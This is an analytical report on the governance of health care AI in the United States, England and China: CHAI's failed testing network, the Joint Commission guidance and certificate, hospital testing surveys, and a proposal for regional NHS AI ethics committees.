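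The claim that CHAI had regulatory power was wrong, and O'Neill himself stressed elsewhere that it had none. The complaint about accountability has more substance, because if hospitals had come to treat a CHAI certificate as essential, a startup that failed to get one would have had no public body to appeal to.

Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the article. Anderson said that no health care provider had left and that several, including the University of Texas, had joined. In February 2026 Signal1 said that CHAI had told its partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified. CHAI replaced the certification scheme with a broader partner programme, which admits companies that sell tools for managing AI.

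CHAI had certified two laboratories by October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. With the certificates withdrawn and the plan abandoned, the national network appears to have no laboratories in late 2026. Some testing goes on outside it. Mayo has said that it runs its own assurance laboratory, and the American Heart Association has been developing a smaller one with the company Dandelion Health for predictive tools in heart disease. The national laboratories were supposed to supply proof that AI tools work. Anderson now thinks the lack of such proof is the industry's main obstacle, according to Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*. He has turned to the states, several of which are setting up "sandboxes", programmes for testing AI under supervision.

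### Endorsement without a statute

By Anderson's account, the plan had collapsed months before O'Neill and Makary attacked it, so the administration's hostility was not the cause. Its more basic problem was that nobody had to use the network. The National Research Act had made ethics review a condition of federal funding, so the new review boards had work and institutions had a reason to pay for them. In 2024, no law required developers to have their tools tested or hospitals to ask for the results. Califf's support brought CHAI attention and probably members, but it could not create demand for testing.

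Officials had sat on CHAI's board and praised its plans, which made it look more powerful than it was and let opponents describe a voluntary scheme as a private regulator. CHAI had the political disadvantages of public authority but could not require anyone to undergo testing. When the government changed, the new officials could end the endorsement with a newspaper article, whereas they would have needed Congress to repeal a statute.

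A statute could have required developers to publish every result, given a public agency the power to inspect laboratories, and settled who pays. Monitoring would still have been expensive, and large companies might have lobbied for rules that suited them. But legislators would at least have had to answer the questions that CHAI's members were still discussing seven months after the non-profit launched.

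*Misaligned by design*, an article on generative AI in Nordic and European primary care, borrows the American idea but gives the work to bodies that already have a legal mandate. Its regional "assurance nodes" would belong to national medicines agencies, the organisations that certify devices under EU law, and research networks of primary-care practices. They would test tools in the local language and on the local mix of cases, and an independent body, not the vendor, would control the process. The nodes are only a proposal and would also need funding, but their authority would not depend on a minister's goodwill. By contrast, CHAI's guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, leaves oversight to each hospital.

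## The Joint Commission guidance that makes each hospital its own overseer

The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation founded in 1951, inspects American hospitals and accredits those that meet its standards. It says it evaluates more than 23,000 health care organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). In September 2025 it published guidance on AI jointly with CHAI, whose plan for national testing laboratories had failed. The guidance leaves each hospital to choose, test and monitor the AI tools it uses.

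### Why hospitals listen to an accreditor

Hospitals pay attention to the Joint Commission because much of their income depends on accreditation. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026), a viewpoint article in JAMA, calls the commission's accreditation requirements a precondition for billing public and private insurers. A hospital can qualify to bill Medicare and Medicaid, the two big public insurance programmes, through the Joint Commission, another approved accreditor or a state inspection. Cohen's statement to the Harvard Gazette that hospitals in almost every state need Joint Commission accreditation to bill these programmes is therefore too strong. Still, accredited hospitals would take a new requirement seriously because the Joint Commission re-evaluates them every few years.

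So far the Joint Commission has not used this power over AI. The guidance and the certificate that followed in 2026 are both voluntary. Cohen thought the guidance might be a sign that AI rules would eventually become part of accreditation.

### What the guidance asks for

Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* applies to predictive and generative tools for clinical care, note-taking, scheduling, billing and dealing with insurers. It therefore includes most of the tools that the FDA never reviews. Besides data security and staff training, it deals with five matters:

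1. Governance. A hospital should have a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise, "ideally in AI if available". It can be part of an existing committee, and it should keep the hospital's board informed.
2. Patient notice. The hospital should tell patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant".
3. Local validation. Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask the vendor how it was tested and whether the vendor will test it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The hospital should also check for bias, alone or with the vendor.
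4. Monitoring. The hospital should check a tool more often if it is close to decisions about patients and could do serious harm.
5. Reporting. Staff should record AI errors in the hospital's usual incident system. The hospital should also send confidential reports, without its name, to an independent body that can warn others.

The guidance leaves hospitals a lot of discretion. It lists someone with expertise in "regulatory/ethical compliance" as one of several people who could sit on the governance body, so a hospital could follow the guidance without involving an ethicist. It also sets no deadline for acting on a fault and does not specify whether the governance body can switch off a tool on its own authority. A hospital's response time would depend on how it filled these gaps.

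The advice on monitoring is sensible for many tools but awkward for generative ones. It allows hospitals to check administrative and documentation tools, including programs that draft notes, only "periodically". But if such a program invents or omits an allergy, a doctor may later rely on the faulty note when prescribing. These programs would rank higher if hospitals ranked tools by the harm a likely error would cause rather than by department.

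Under the guidance, hospitals should agree a channel for vendors to tell them about changes to a model, so that the hospital can run an extra check. This would help hospitals detect problems, as long as the vendor knows about the change. Vendors may also supply the monitoring, for instance through a dashboard. That may be the only option a small hospital can afford, but it means relying on the seller to report that its own product has got worse.

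### Playbooks, a certificate and a reporting network

CHAI turned the guidance into more detailed playbooks in late May 2026, after workshops and consultation with more than 100 health care organisations. The playbooks set baseline controls for areas such as risk assessment, data management and dealing with outside suppliers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Each organisation is expected to interpret the controls for its own circumstances.

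The Joint Commission launched its certificate days later, on 1 June. Organisations can apply without Joint Commission accreditation, and the certificate covers how they manage AI but doesn't validate any individual tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could have good procedures and still be using a bad sepsis alarm, but if the procedures work, it should find out sooner than other hospitals would.

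The certificate has five headings: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency with training. Outside reporting, one of the guidance's seven elements, is not among them, though the detailed standards may still include it. Dropping it would be odd, since it is the only part of the guidance that helps one hospital learn from another's mistakes.

Hospitals can now send such reports to ECRI, a patient safety non-profit that opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Blinded reports are suitable for faults that every customer shares, as long as the reports name the tool and its version. They are less useful for faults specific to one site, because other hospitals would need to know something about that site to judge whether they might have the same problem.

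The Joint Commission's leaders say they designed the certificate for small rural clinics as well as major health systems, according to *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026). New Jersey's largest health network, Hackensack Meridian Health, was the first organisation to earn it, in July 2026. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) lists the areas that the Joint Commission examined but gives no error rates or examples of tools it changed or rejected. This early success by a rich network is consistent with what critics of the guidance would have predicted, but one case doesn't show that small hospitals cannot qualify.

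The American College of Radiology is also introducing specialist accreditation, which will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Radiologists can judge radiology software better than a general inspector can, but the FDA already reviews more AI in radiology than in any other specialty.

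### The objection in JAMA

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen like much of the guidance and call it an important framework. They accept that it was written in a country with no national system for assessing most health AI. Their main objection is that thousands of organisations would each have to do the same work.

They compare this with how hospitals hire doctors. A hospital checks a doctor's record before letting them practise there, but it relies on a state licence as evidence of basic competence. No agency provides an equivalent for AI, so every hospital has to assess it from scratch or trust the vendor.

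Small hospitals are likely to trust the vendor. According to Palmieri and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds and may lack the expertise and budget for an independent bias audit. (The share with fewer than 100 beds is closer to half among general acute hospitals outside the federal system.) Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that many hospital systems probably couldn't follow the guidance if they took it seriously, and would have to decide whether to use AI at all. Like Price, he worried that the hospitals with the most to gain would miss out, and added that their patients' data might be used to train models that never benefit them.

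The guidance could matter in court even while it is voluntary. Courts ask whether a hospital took reasonable care, and they may use guidance from reputable bodies to decide. A doctor sued over an AI error could cite the guidance to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job. A poor hospital could then be held liable for not making checks it couldn't afford, although Palmieri and colleagues note that courts may take limited resources into account.

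They also think the rules on patient notice are too vague. Surgeons do not ask patients to consent to a particular scalpel, and it is unclear whether every radiologist's report that involved AI should carry a disclaimer. The words "appropriate" and "relevant" leave each hospital to decide, so two neighbouring hospitals using the same program could both follow the guidance and tell their patients different things.

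The FDA would need a much larger budget to review all health AI centrally, and companies would have to pay for the evidence it demanded. Palmieri and colleagues think more central review might still save money overall by reducing duplication. They do not estimate the saving, but a rough calculation gives some idea of it.

### Ten tools and a hundred hospitals

Cohen's figure of $300,000 to $500,000 for vetting one complex algorithm is second-hand, and it may be too high for a simple tool or a hospital with simpler vetting methods.

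A hospital could realistically have ten such tools, since hospitals that used AI in 2025 reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of 16, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Vetting all ten would cost $3 million to $5 million. If a hundred hospitals each vetted the same ten tools, they would spend $300 million to $500 million in total.

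Now suppose one organisation vets the ten tools and the hundred hospitals share the bill. Each hospital still needs some local validation, which might cost a tenth of a full review, or half if the tool depends heavily on local routines. These fractions are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Cost to each hospital | Cost to all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital vets all ten tools | $3 million to $5 million | $300 million to $500 million |
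| One shared review, no local tests | $30,000 to $50,000 | $3 million to $5 million |
| Shared review, and local tests at 10% of the full price | $330,000 to $550,000 | $33 million to $55 million |
| Shared review, and local tests at 50% of the full price | $1.53 million to $2.55 million | $153 million to $255 million |

Sharing saves each hospital 89% in the third row and 49% in the fourth. The price of the shared review hardly affects the result, since doubling it would add at most $50,000 per hospital. Nearly all the remaining cost comes from local tests, which Cohen's figure does not separate from other costs. To make oversight affordable, someone would need to work out which local tests are necessary and how to do them cheaply.

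The table covers only the first review. If all ten tools changed every three months and a hospital repeated the cheaper local tests after each change, it would spend $1.2 million to $2 million a year on those tests alone.

### How many hospitals test their tools

In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues published a national study in *Health Affairs* based on a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had developed models themselves. Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources were buying products "off the shelf" that might not suit their patients.

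Money is one explanation among several. Nong's team suggested that hospitals might also underestimate the harm, lack technical staff, see no financial incentive or believe that nobody required them to test, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Guidance from an accreditor could change that last belief, but it doesn't supply staff or money.

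*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the same annual survey, found that in 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. The table gives the share that had tested all or most of their models, which is a better measure of routine practice.

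| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% |

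Testing became more common overall, but hardly at all in independent hospitals. The gap in accuracy testing between them and hospitals in health systems grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in a year. The small fall among independent hospitals may be due to chance, because only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI.

Size made much less difference than belonging to a health system. A small hospital in a large system can presumably use its parent's data scientists, which is encouraging if large centres are to help small ones. But the survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated models on data from the "hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes because its parent had tested the tool in a distant city, even though that test might miss faults specific to the rural site.

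The figures have other weaknesses. Only about half the hospitals responded in 2024, and they reported on themselves without having to show what their tests involved. Most of those that did not report accuracy testing said they did not know whether it had taken place, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. Two-thirds of hospitals had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI, and three-quarters gave the job to more than one person or group. This may bring in more expertise, but it risks diluting responsibility, as repeated ethics reviews do.

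None of these figures covers generative AI, which has spread quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 31.5% of hospitals used a generative model built into their electronic records system in 2024. By 2025 the equivalent figure was 61%, or 77% including separate programs. Note-drafting was the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. Richwine and colleagues measured adoption but not testing, so there is no comparable national figure for how many hospitals check the notes.

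In the 2024 survey, 28% of hospitals that used predictive AI but did not routinely test or monitor it in any of the ways listed were already using generative AI. Among hospitals that routinely tested their predictive AI for accuracy and bias and monitored it after adoption, 40% were using generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. These figures are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that some hospitals waited until they could test a generative tool, while others went ahead with little experience of testing AI.

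Data on generative AI use in 2025 only partly support Cohen's prediction that poorer hospitals will go without AI. Independent hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use it. But critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, were about as likely to use it as other hospitals after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for differences such as ownership and finances. They had lagged by eight percentage points in using predictive AI. Generative tools are easier to adopt because many of them need little structured data from a hospital's records, but that doesn't make them easier to check. Under voluntary guidance, a hospital that can't afford to test a tool can still buy it, so rich and poor hospitals may increasingly use the same programs, with only the rich ones knowing how well they work.

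### Help from larger centres

The Health AI Partnership, based at Duke University with a network of more than 22 organisations, tries to give small providers the expertise they lack. In 2024 it started a pilot in which larger "hub" institutions advise smaller "spokes". *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes the five spokes, which are four federally qualified health centres (federally supported clinics that serve poor areas) in California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota, and a community hospital in North Carolina.

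Each site chose one tool to work on. Two chose generative scribes, two AI products from their records vendor, and one an FDA-approved device. The hubs hold monthly sessions on good practice and offer office hours for individual questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’*, the programme lasts 12 months and takes sites through eight decisions about buying and governing AI. The Arizona centre came to it through the partnership's free webinars.

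Similar arrangements work elsewhere in medicine, such as telestroke programmes, in which specialists at a stroke centre advise rural hospitals by video. *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, which sets out the partnership's reasoning, distinguishes these programmes, which spread a known best practice, from networks that pool experience because nobody yet knows what the best practice is. Generative AI mostly belongs in the second group. A stroke specialist can tell a rural doctor which treatment to give, but an AI specialist at Duke has no equally settled method for testing a scribe, so the hubs may learn as much from the spokes as they teach them.

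Independent evaluators are still studying the pilot, so there is no evidence yet that the five sites found more faults, rejected more tools or acted faster than they would have without help. The sites entered through a competitive application, so they are probably better organised than most providers of their kind. The partnership avoids putting compliance first, for fear of discouraging the use of AI, and it helps sites with products they have already made a priority. It is therefore more an adviser than an overseer, and the sites still decide whether to stop a tool.

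Scale is a bigger problem. Everson and colleagues report that the United States has 4,376 non-federal general acute hospitals, 31% of which are independent. That is about 1,365 independent hospitals. At five sites a year, a programme of this size would take more than 270 years to reach them all, even if it took no more clinics. A hundred such programmes could do it in under three years, but they would need a hundred sets of hubs with experts to spare. Charities are paying for the pilot.

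Coaching also leaves much of the duplication in place, because the two sites with scribes would each run their own evaluation, even if both learned to do it well. The hubs could save more work by publishing a standard test for scribes and every site's results. The next clinic would then only have to test a scribe on its own accents, abbreviations and routines.

CHAI planned something closer to this for community health centres. According to Fierce Healthcare, it wanted its network of testing companies to validate models for clinics that serve poor patients, and it planned AI courses for the clinics' leaders. But CHAI has since dropped the certification scheme behind that network. Minnesota has set up a statewide hub to do research and collect resources for different kinds of health organisations, according to a summary in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*.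 Federal money might come from the Rural Health Transformation Program, which Richwine and colleagues suggest could help rural hospitals build their ability to use AI. A state that received some could spend it on a few hours of a consultant's time for each small hospital, or on one team to test the ten most common tools and send someone to help with local checks.

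## The proposal for seven regional AI ethics committees in the English NHS

Hospitals and clinics in England mostly do their own reviews of AI, although sharing them should be easier than in the United States because England has one publicly funded health service. John Uttley, innovation director of NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU, which provides support services to other parts of the NHS, has proposed that seven regional committees take over much of this work. He sets out the idea, which is not NHS policy, in the CSU's *Building a Shared Framework for AI Governance in the NHS*, where he calls it a working concept and asks for comments.

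### Many organisations, each with its own rules

The English NHS is made up of many separate organisations. Trusts run the hospitals, general practitioners (GPs) work in their own practices, and integrated care boards (ICBs) plan and pay for services in their areas. In an earlier article, *Why the NHS needs a unified AI Ethics Framework* (NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU), Uttley says these organisations handle AI ethics like 42 orchestras playing their own versions of one song. Some have thorough frameworks, while others leave out essentials such as a check for bias. One trust may class a tool as medium risk while a neighbouring trust classes it as high risk, so a patient's protection depends on where they live.

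Some organisations had no framework to compare. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025), a trust in the north of England, said in response to a freedom of information request that it had no AI policy and no process for approving AI tools, though both were on a committee's agenda. This is only one trust, but GPs have similar complaints. *Recommendations from the South West Clinical Senate Council* (Andrews-Evans, Baldwin and Ficarotta, 2026) cites a study in which 28% of GPs already used AI, mostly for paperwork, and were worried about liability and the lack of consistent national standards.

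The worry about liability is reasonable. According to NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *AI in UK Healthcare*, a patient harmed by an AI tool will usually sue the clinician or the trust. To win against the supplier, the patient would have to show that the product was defective, which is hard with an opaque model that keeps changing. Contracts could shift some of the cost to suppliers, but they often don't cover drift or long-term monitoring. Trusts have procurement and safety staff who can negotiate, but GP practices usually don't.

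Uttley wants the basic rules to be national so that protection doesn't vary, but would let local organisations add safeguards. He also thinks the rules will fail if the people applying them cannot judge a bias test or question a developer's explanation of its model. Existing committees that just add AI to their agendas could end up approving systems without properly examining them. Each region would therefore train one expert team, which would help smaller organisations with templates and mentoring.

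This is a good argument for having fewer committees, but not for having seven rather than one. The main reason for seven seems to be practical. NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, already has seven regions, and they are responsible for innovation.

### What the committees would do

The plan has five main parts:

1. Any NHS organisation could submit a tool for ethics and safety review through a shared online portal.
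2. One committee's approval, with any conditions it set, would apply throughout England.
3. A registry that all NHS organisations could search would list approved, rejected and withdrawn tools, with the reasons for each decision.
4. The committees would draft standard contract clauses that made suppliers liable for faults and gave them duties after the sale.
5. Each committee would monitor one family of products in use, such as imaging or transcription tools.

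In NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *Who Watches the Machines?*, Uttley calls for plain-language public summaries of the reviews of riskier tools, and a public dashboard that shows whether each product's checks are up to date. The public would still see less than NHS staff. He also wants the committees to include patient members with the same say as clinicians and managers, and independent members with no stake in a quick launch. All of them would need training. His example of what can otherwise go wrong is the Royal Free hospital trust in London, which did not properly inform patients when it shared 1.6 million patient records with Google DeepMind to help detect kidney injury.

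The plan includes no budget, staffing figures or target for how long a review should take.

### A note-drafting program from Birmingham to Cornwall

Suppose a GP practice in Birmingham wants to use a program that drafts notes. The practice uploads a proposal to the portal, and the Midlands committee presumably handles it, although Uttley does not say how the committees would divide applications.

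The committee first decides how risky the tool is. NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes three levels of risk, which Uttley already uses in his organisation. The level depends on six factors, including how many people the tool affects, how severe the harm could be and whether anyone can explain its decisions. A chatbot that answers staff questions about HR policy gets a basic review, while a diagnostic tool needs review by a full ethics board, independent validation and a human check on every output.

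Note-drafting programs are hard to classify under this scheme. In *From Ethics to Assurance*, a later article from NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU, Uttley puts summarisation tools in the low-risk group with administrative software. Like the Joint Commission's guidance, this classification understates the harm a wrong note can do. A committee that took the severity factor seriously might well choose a higher risk level.

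Suppose the Midlands committee approves the program on condition that a clinician checks every note. The decision and the reasons go into the registry. A practice in Cornwall can then read the condition, along with the rest of the program's entry, and buy the program with a standard contract. Uttley calls this nationwide approval an "innovation passport", a term from the government's 10-Year Health Plan.

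Under the proposal, the Cornish practice would still have to follow NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* before using the program. The guidance tells each organisation to assign a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and assess the risks to patients' data. The organisation should also check that the program works with different accents, and collect its own monitoring data rather than rely on the manufacturer's. The passport would save the practice an ethics review, and the committee's published reasoning might make the safety case quicker to write.

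### A wrong dose in Newcastle

A few months later, the vendor updates the program, and a practice in Newcastle notices that the program has written "50 mg" where the doctor said "15 mg". The practice can stop using it that afternoon. The practice reports the fault to its ICB, which passes the report to the committee that monitors transcription tools, perhaps the one in the North West.

The plan is strongest here because one team would receive reports about the program from the whole country, so it could find out whether the fault occurred everywhere or only with Newcastle accents. Seven committees that each watched all the products in their own region would take longer to notice the pattern.

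It is less clear who could make everyone else stop. The table combines Uttley's plan with his account of what the national regulators can do now.

| Body | What it could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| GP practice | Stop using the program and report the fault | Cannot stop other practices |
| ICB | Pass on the report and oversee local use | Covers only its own area |
| Committee for transcription tools | Compare reports from all regions and ask for a review | No legal power of its own |
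| NHS England and the health department | Publish a warning and hold the supplier to its contracts | Depends on what the contracts say |
| MHRA, the medical products regulator | Enforce the law on medical devices | Only if the program is a device |
| Care Quality Commission | Inspect whether the practice is safe | Regulates providers, not products |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Enforce data protection law | Does not judge clinical safety |
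| Health Services Safety Investigations Body | Investigate and recommend changes | Does not decide who is legally responsible |

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets evidence standards for digital tools, would also keep its role but would have little to do in an emergency.

On 29 July 2026, the MHRA clarified its position. According to its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a program that only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to check is not a medical device, but an identical program is one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". So the MHRA, the regulator with the strongest powers over products, could not use them against the faulty program unless the vendor had made such a claim or added a medical function. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the guidance dismayed doctors and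 patient advocates, who said it relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they had not been trained to assess.

In Uttley's plan, the public dashboard could show the program as "suspended", but he doesn't say who would set that status or whether practices would have to act on it. He expects trusts to check the dashboard before they buy a product or renew a contract, but a practice mid-contract would have little reason to look. The national safety bulletins he also proposes would reach more users. Unlike approval, which would take effect everywhere at once, withdrawal would still depend on each practice reading a bulletin and acting on it.

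Standard contracts could fix this by requiring suppliers to go back to the previous version within a day of a suspension. The dose error would then disappear from all practices at about the same time, whether or not anyone had read the bulletin. Uttley wants contracts to include clauses on suspension and repair, but has not drafted them. The clauses would also have to specify whose decision counts. The Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* explains that the network argued, in evidence to the National Commission on AI regulation, that poorly defined responsibility is a bigger risk than shared responsibility. The proposal shares out responsibility sensibly, but does not define who decides to stop a tool.

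The review schedule also seems too slow for generative tools. High-risk systems would be reviewed every year, with extra checks after retraining or a reported incident. Low-risk systems would be reviewed every two to three years or when the vendor released a major version. A note-drafting program that counted as low risk and changed every three months could go through eight to twelve updates between reviews, and the vendor would have a say in which ones were "major".

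More frequent checks would require many more staff. NHS England lists 30 transcription suppliers. If each supplier updated one product every quarter, the committee for transcription tools would have 120 updates to check each year, or more than two a week. Stanford's team, by comparison, expected to complete twelve assessment stages a year.

### Seven chances to pass

Mutual recognition saves work because one committee's approval covers the whole country, but it also lets a vendor rejected by one committee try the next. Suppose each committee wrongly approves an unsafe tool 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all seven reject the tool is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, so a vendor that can apply to all seven has about a 30% chance of getting it approved.

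The vendor would have a 30% chance of getting the tool into at least one region with or without mutual recognition. But mutual recognition would raise the risk for patients in any particular region from 5% to 30%, because one committee's approval would let the tool into every region.

Under Uttley's plan, NHS organisations, rather than vendors, submit tools to the committees. This does little to stop a vendor from trying several committees, because a vendor with customers in every region can ask one in each region to apply.

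The assumption of independence probably makes the figure too high, because committees that read the same vendor's test report will tend to make the same mistakes. Differences in strictness have the opposite effect. Suppose one committee wrongly approves 20% of unsafe tools and the other six approve 2.5%. The average is still 5%, but a vendor that knows which committee is lenient has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe tool approved with a single application. Vendors may also look for the fastest committee.

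The table compares some possible rules, assuming that a committee becomes more careful when it can see that another has rejected the tool, and then wrongly approves only 1% of unsafe tools.

| Rule | Chance that an unsafe tool is approved nationally |
|---|---|
| Vendor may try all seven committees, which cannot see earlier rejections | 30% |
| Vendor may try all seven, and each can see earlier rejections | 11% |
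| One assigned committee and no second application | 5% |
| One assigned committee, then one appeal to another that can see the rejection | 6% |
| Two assigned committees, both of which must approve | 0.25% |

Uttley's registry would make rejections visible, which on these assumptions would alone remove almost two-thirds of the risk. The record would have to begin when an organisation submits a tool. Otherwise, a vendor that expected a rejection could have the application withdrawn and start again elsewhere with no record of the first attempt.

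He does not mention assigning applications to committees or banning repeat applications. Assigning each application to the region it comes from would not work well, since the vendor could choose which customer applied. The NHS could instead assign committees at random or by type of product. Assigning them by product fits the plan better, because each committee would already be monitoring one product family and would know its common faults. But the transcription committee would then in effect be a national body, and there would be no decisions from other committees to show if it was lenient.

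A ban on repeat applications needs a definition of "repeat". If every quarterly release counts as a new tool, even a single assigned committee has four chances a year to make a mistake, and the risk of at least one mistake that year rises to about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The committee should therefore treat a new version as a continuation of the old case and ask what the vendor has changed.

A strict ban would also unfairly shut some safe tools out of the entire NHS. If the first committee wrongly rejects 10% of safe tools, allowing one appeal would reduce the share shut out from 10% to 2%, even if the second committee wrongly rejected 20% of the safe tools it saw. The appeal adds only about one percentage point to the risk from unsafe tools, so it seems worth having. Requiring two approvals is much safer than the other rules if the committees are independent, but it doubles the work and rejects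 more safe tools. It would make most sense for high-risk products.

The same problem could arise before a tool reaches a committee. Uttley wants vendors to pay accredited assessors to audit their products and wants the NHS to receive the reports too. Sharing the reports is a clear improvement on the American testing service that let developers decide whether to publish. But if vendors can choose their assessors, they will have a reason to choose lenient ones, so the NHS would do better to choose the assessors itself.

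A single national review would avoid the problem of choosing among committees. Zaid Al-Fagih, a former NHS doctor who runs the clinical AI company Rhazes AI, recommends one in *AI won't wait for regulators*, with hospitals and practices deciding how to use the approved tools. His company would benefit from easier approval, but the division of work is sensible. A regional committee is not especially well placed to judge whether a program invents drug doses, which is mostly a national question, or whether it understands patients in Newcastle, which is a local one.

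### What has happened to the plan

No NHS body appears to have adopted the proposal. Uttley planned to test it with three groups of patients and members of the public, and to discuss it with colleagues in the NHS and the health department. He does not seem to have published any results.

The health minister Karin Smyth (2025) confirmed in *NHS England*, a parliamentary answer, that the government was abolishing commissioning support units, including Uttley's. According to another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, other NHS organisations will absorb the units' work as part of a simpler structure. In *Strategic Opportunity*, Uttley invited NHS organisations to take over his digital innovation team. Uttley (2026) reports in *Heath Innovation West Midlands Consultancy Launched* that a regional innovation body hired the team in April 2026 to assess the body's use of data and digital technology.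 The work included workshops on AI but was not a trial of the committees.

According to NHS England's *Direct commissioning update*, the regional staff who commission services are due to move in April 2027 to seven offices, each hosted by an ICB. There would still be seven areas in which to set up committees, but their hosts might not be the organisations Uttley had in mind.

National policy has taken a different approach. The government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations in October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but the summary in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* does not mention regional ethics committees.

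### The regional and shared oversight that exists

Uttley chairs a Midlands group in which NHS organisations try to agree on consistent ways to check AI tools, according to NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *John Uttley*. It is the existing body most similar to his proposed committees, but there is no sign that it can approve a tool on behalf of other organisations.

In February 2026 the council of the South West Clinical Senate, which advises the region's health services, recommended national frameworks for AI in line with NICE and the MHRA, small pilots before wider use, continued monitoring and rapid sharing of lessons across the region. The senate cannot impose these recommendations, so Andrews-Evans and colleagues address them to the leaders of the health system. The advice supports Uttley's view that practice varies too much between areas, but the senate does not ask for a regional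 body to approve tools.

Transcription tools already go through a limited regional check. NHS England tells organisations to seek assurance from their integrated care board and regional team before starting a pilot, which can last up to four months. One region's assurance does not count in the others, so all seven regions could still examine the same tool.

A national registry for these tools opened in January 2026 with 19 suppliers, according to HTN's *NHS England lists 19 suppliers meeting criteria for ambient voice registry* (2026). It now has 30. It resembles a small version of Uttley's registry, but suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their supporting evidence is complete. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local organisation. A practice can therefore see which suppliers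 have submitted complete evidence, but not which tools other organisations have rejected, or why.

The registry used to require suppliers to register their products with the MHRA as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objected that the July guidance departed from this. The guidance therefore leaves more of the responsibility with the organisations that use the tools. In a joint letter sent the same day, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the two agencies told boards to make sure their contracts let them monitor performance and deal with new risks, including when the underlying model changes. A large trust may be able to negotiate such terms, but a GP practice would probably need the standard clauses that Uttley wants written.

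The letter also announced a centre of excellence for transcription tools, which NHS England will set up with trusts that have used them successfully. The centre is supposed to collect evidence and spread good practice. The letter gives it no role in approving or suspending products. However, it could adopt one of Uttley's ideas without new powers by asking trusts which programs they have turned down or switched off and adding their reasons to the registry.

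## China's AI ethics service centres

The seven English committees have only been proposed, but the Chinese government has already written rules for "AI science and technology ethics review and service centres", which review AI projects on behalf of other organisations. A service centre can suspend a project it has approved, a power that Stanford's HEAL-AI lacks and that Uttley's plan does not give his committees. However, the rules mainly concern research and development, so they may not cover a hospital that only buys a finished tool.

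### From the draft to the rules in force

In August 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other bodies, including the National Health Commission, published draft AI ethics measures for comment. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The final version is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect on the day of issue. A Chinese Academy of Sciences institute reprinted the full Chinese text in its newsletter *清风物语* (2026). The ministry announced the measures on 3 April as the joint work of ten departments, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

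The measures are mandatory, although they are still labelled "trial". They are ministerial rules rather than a statute, and create no penalties of their own. The authorities are to punish breaches under existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress.

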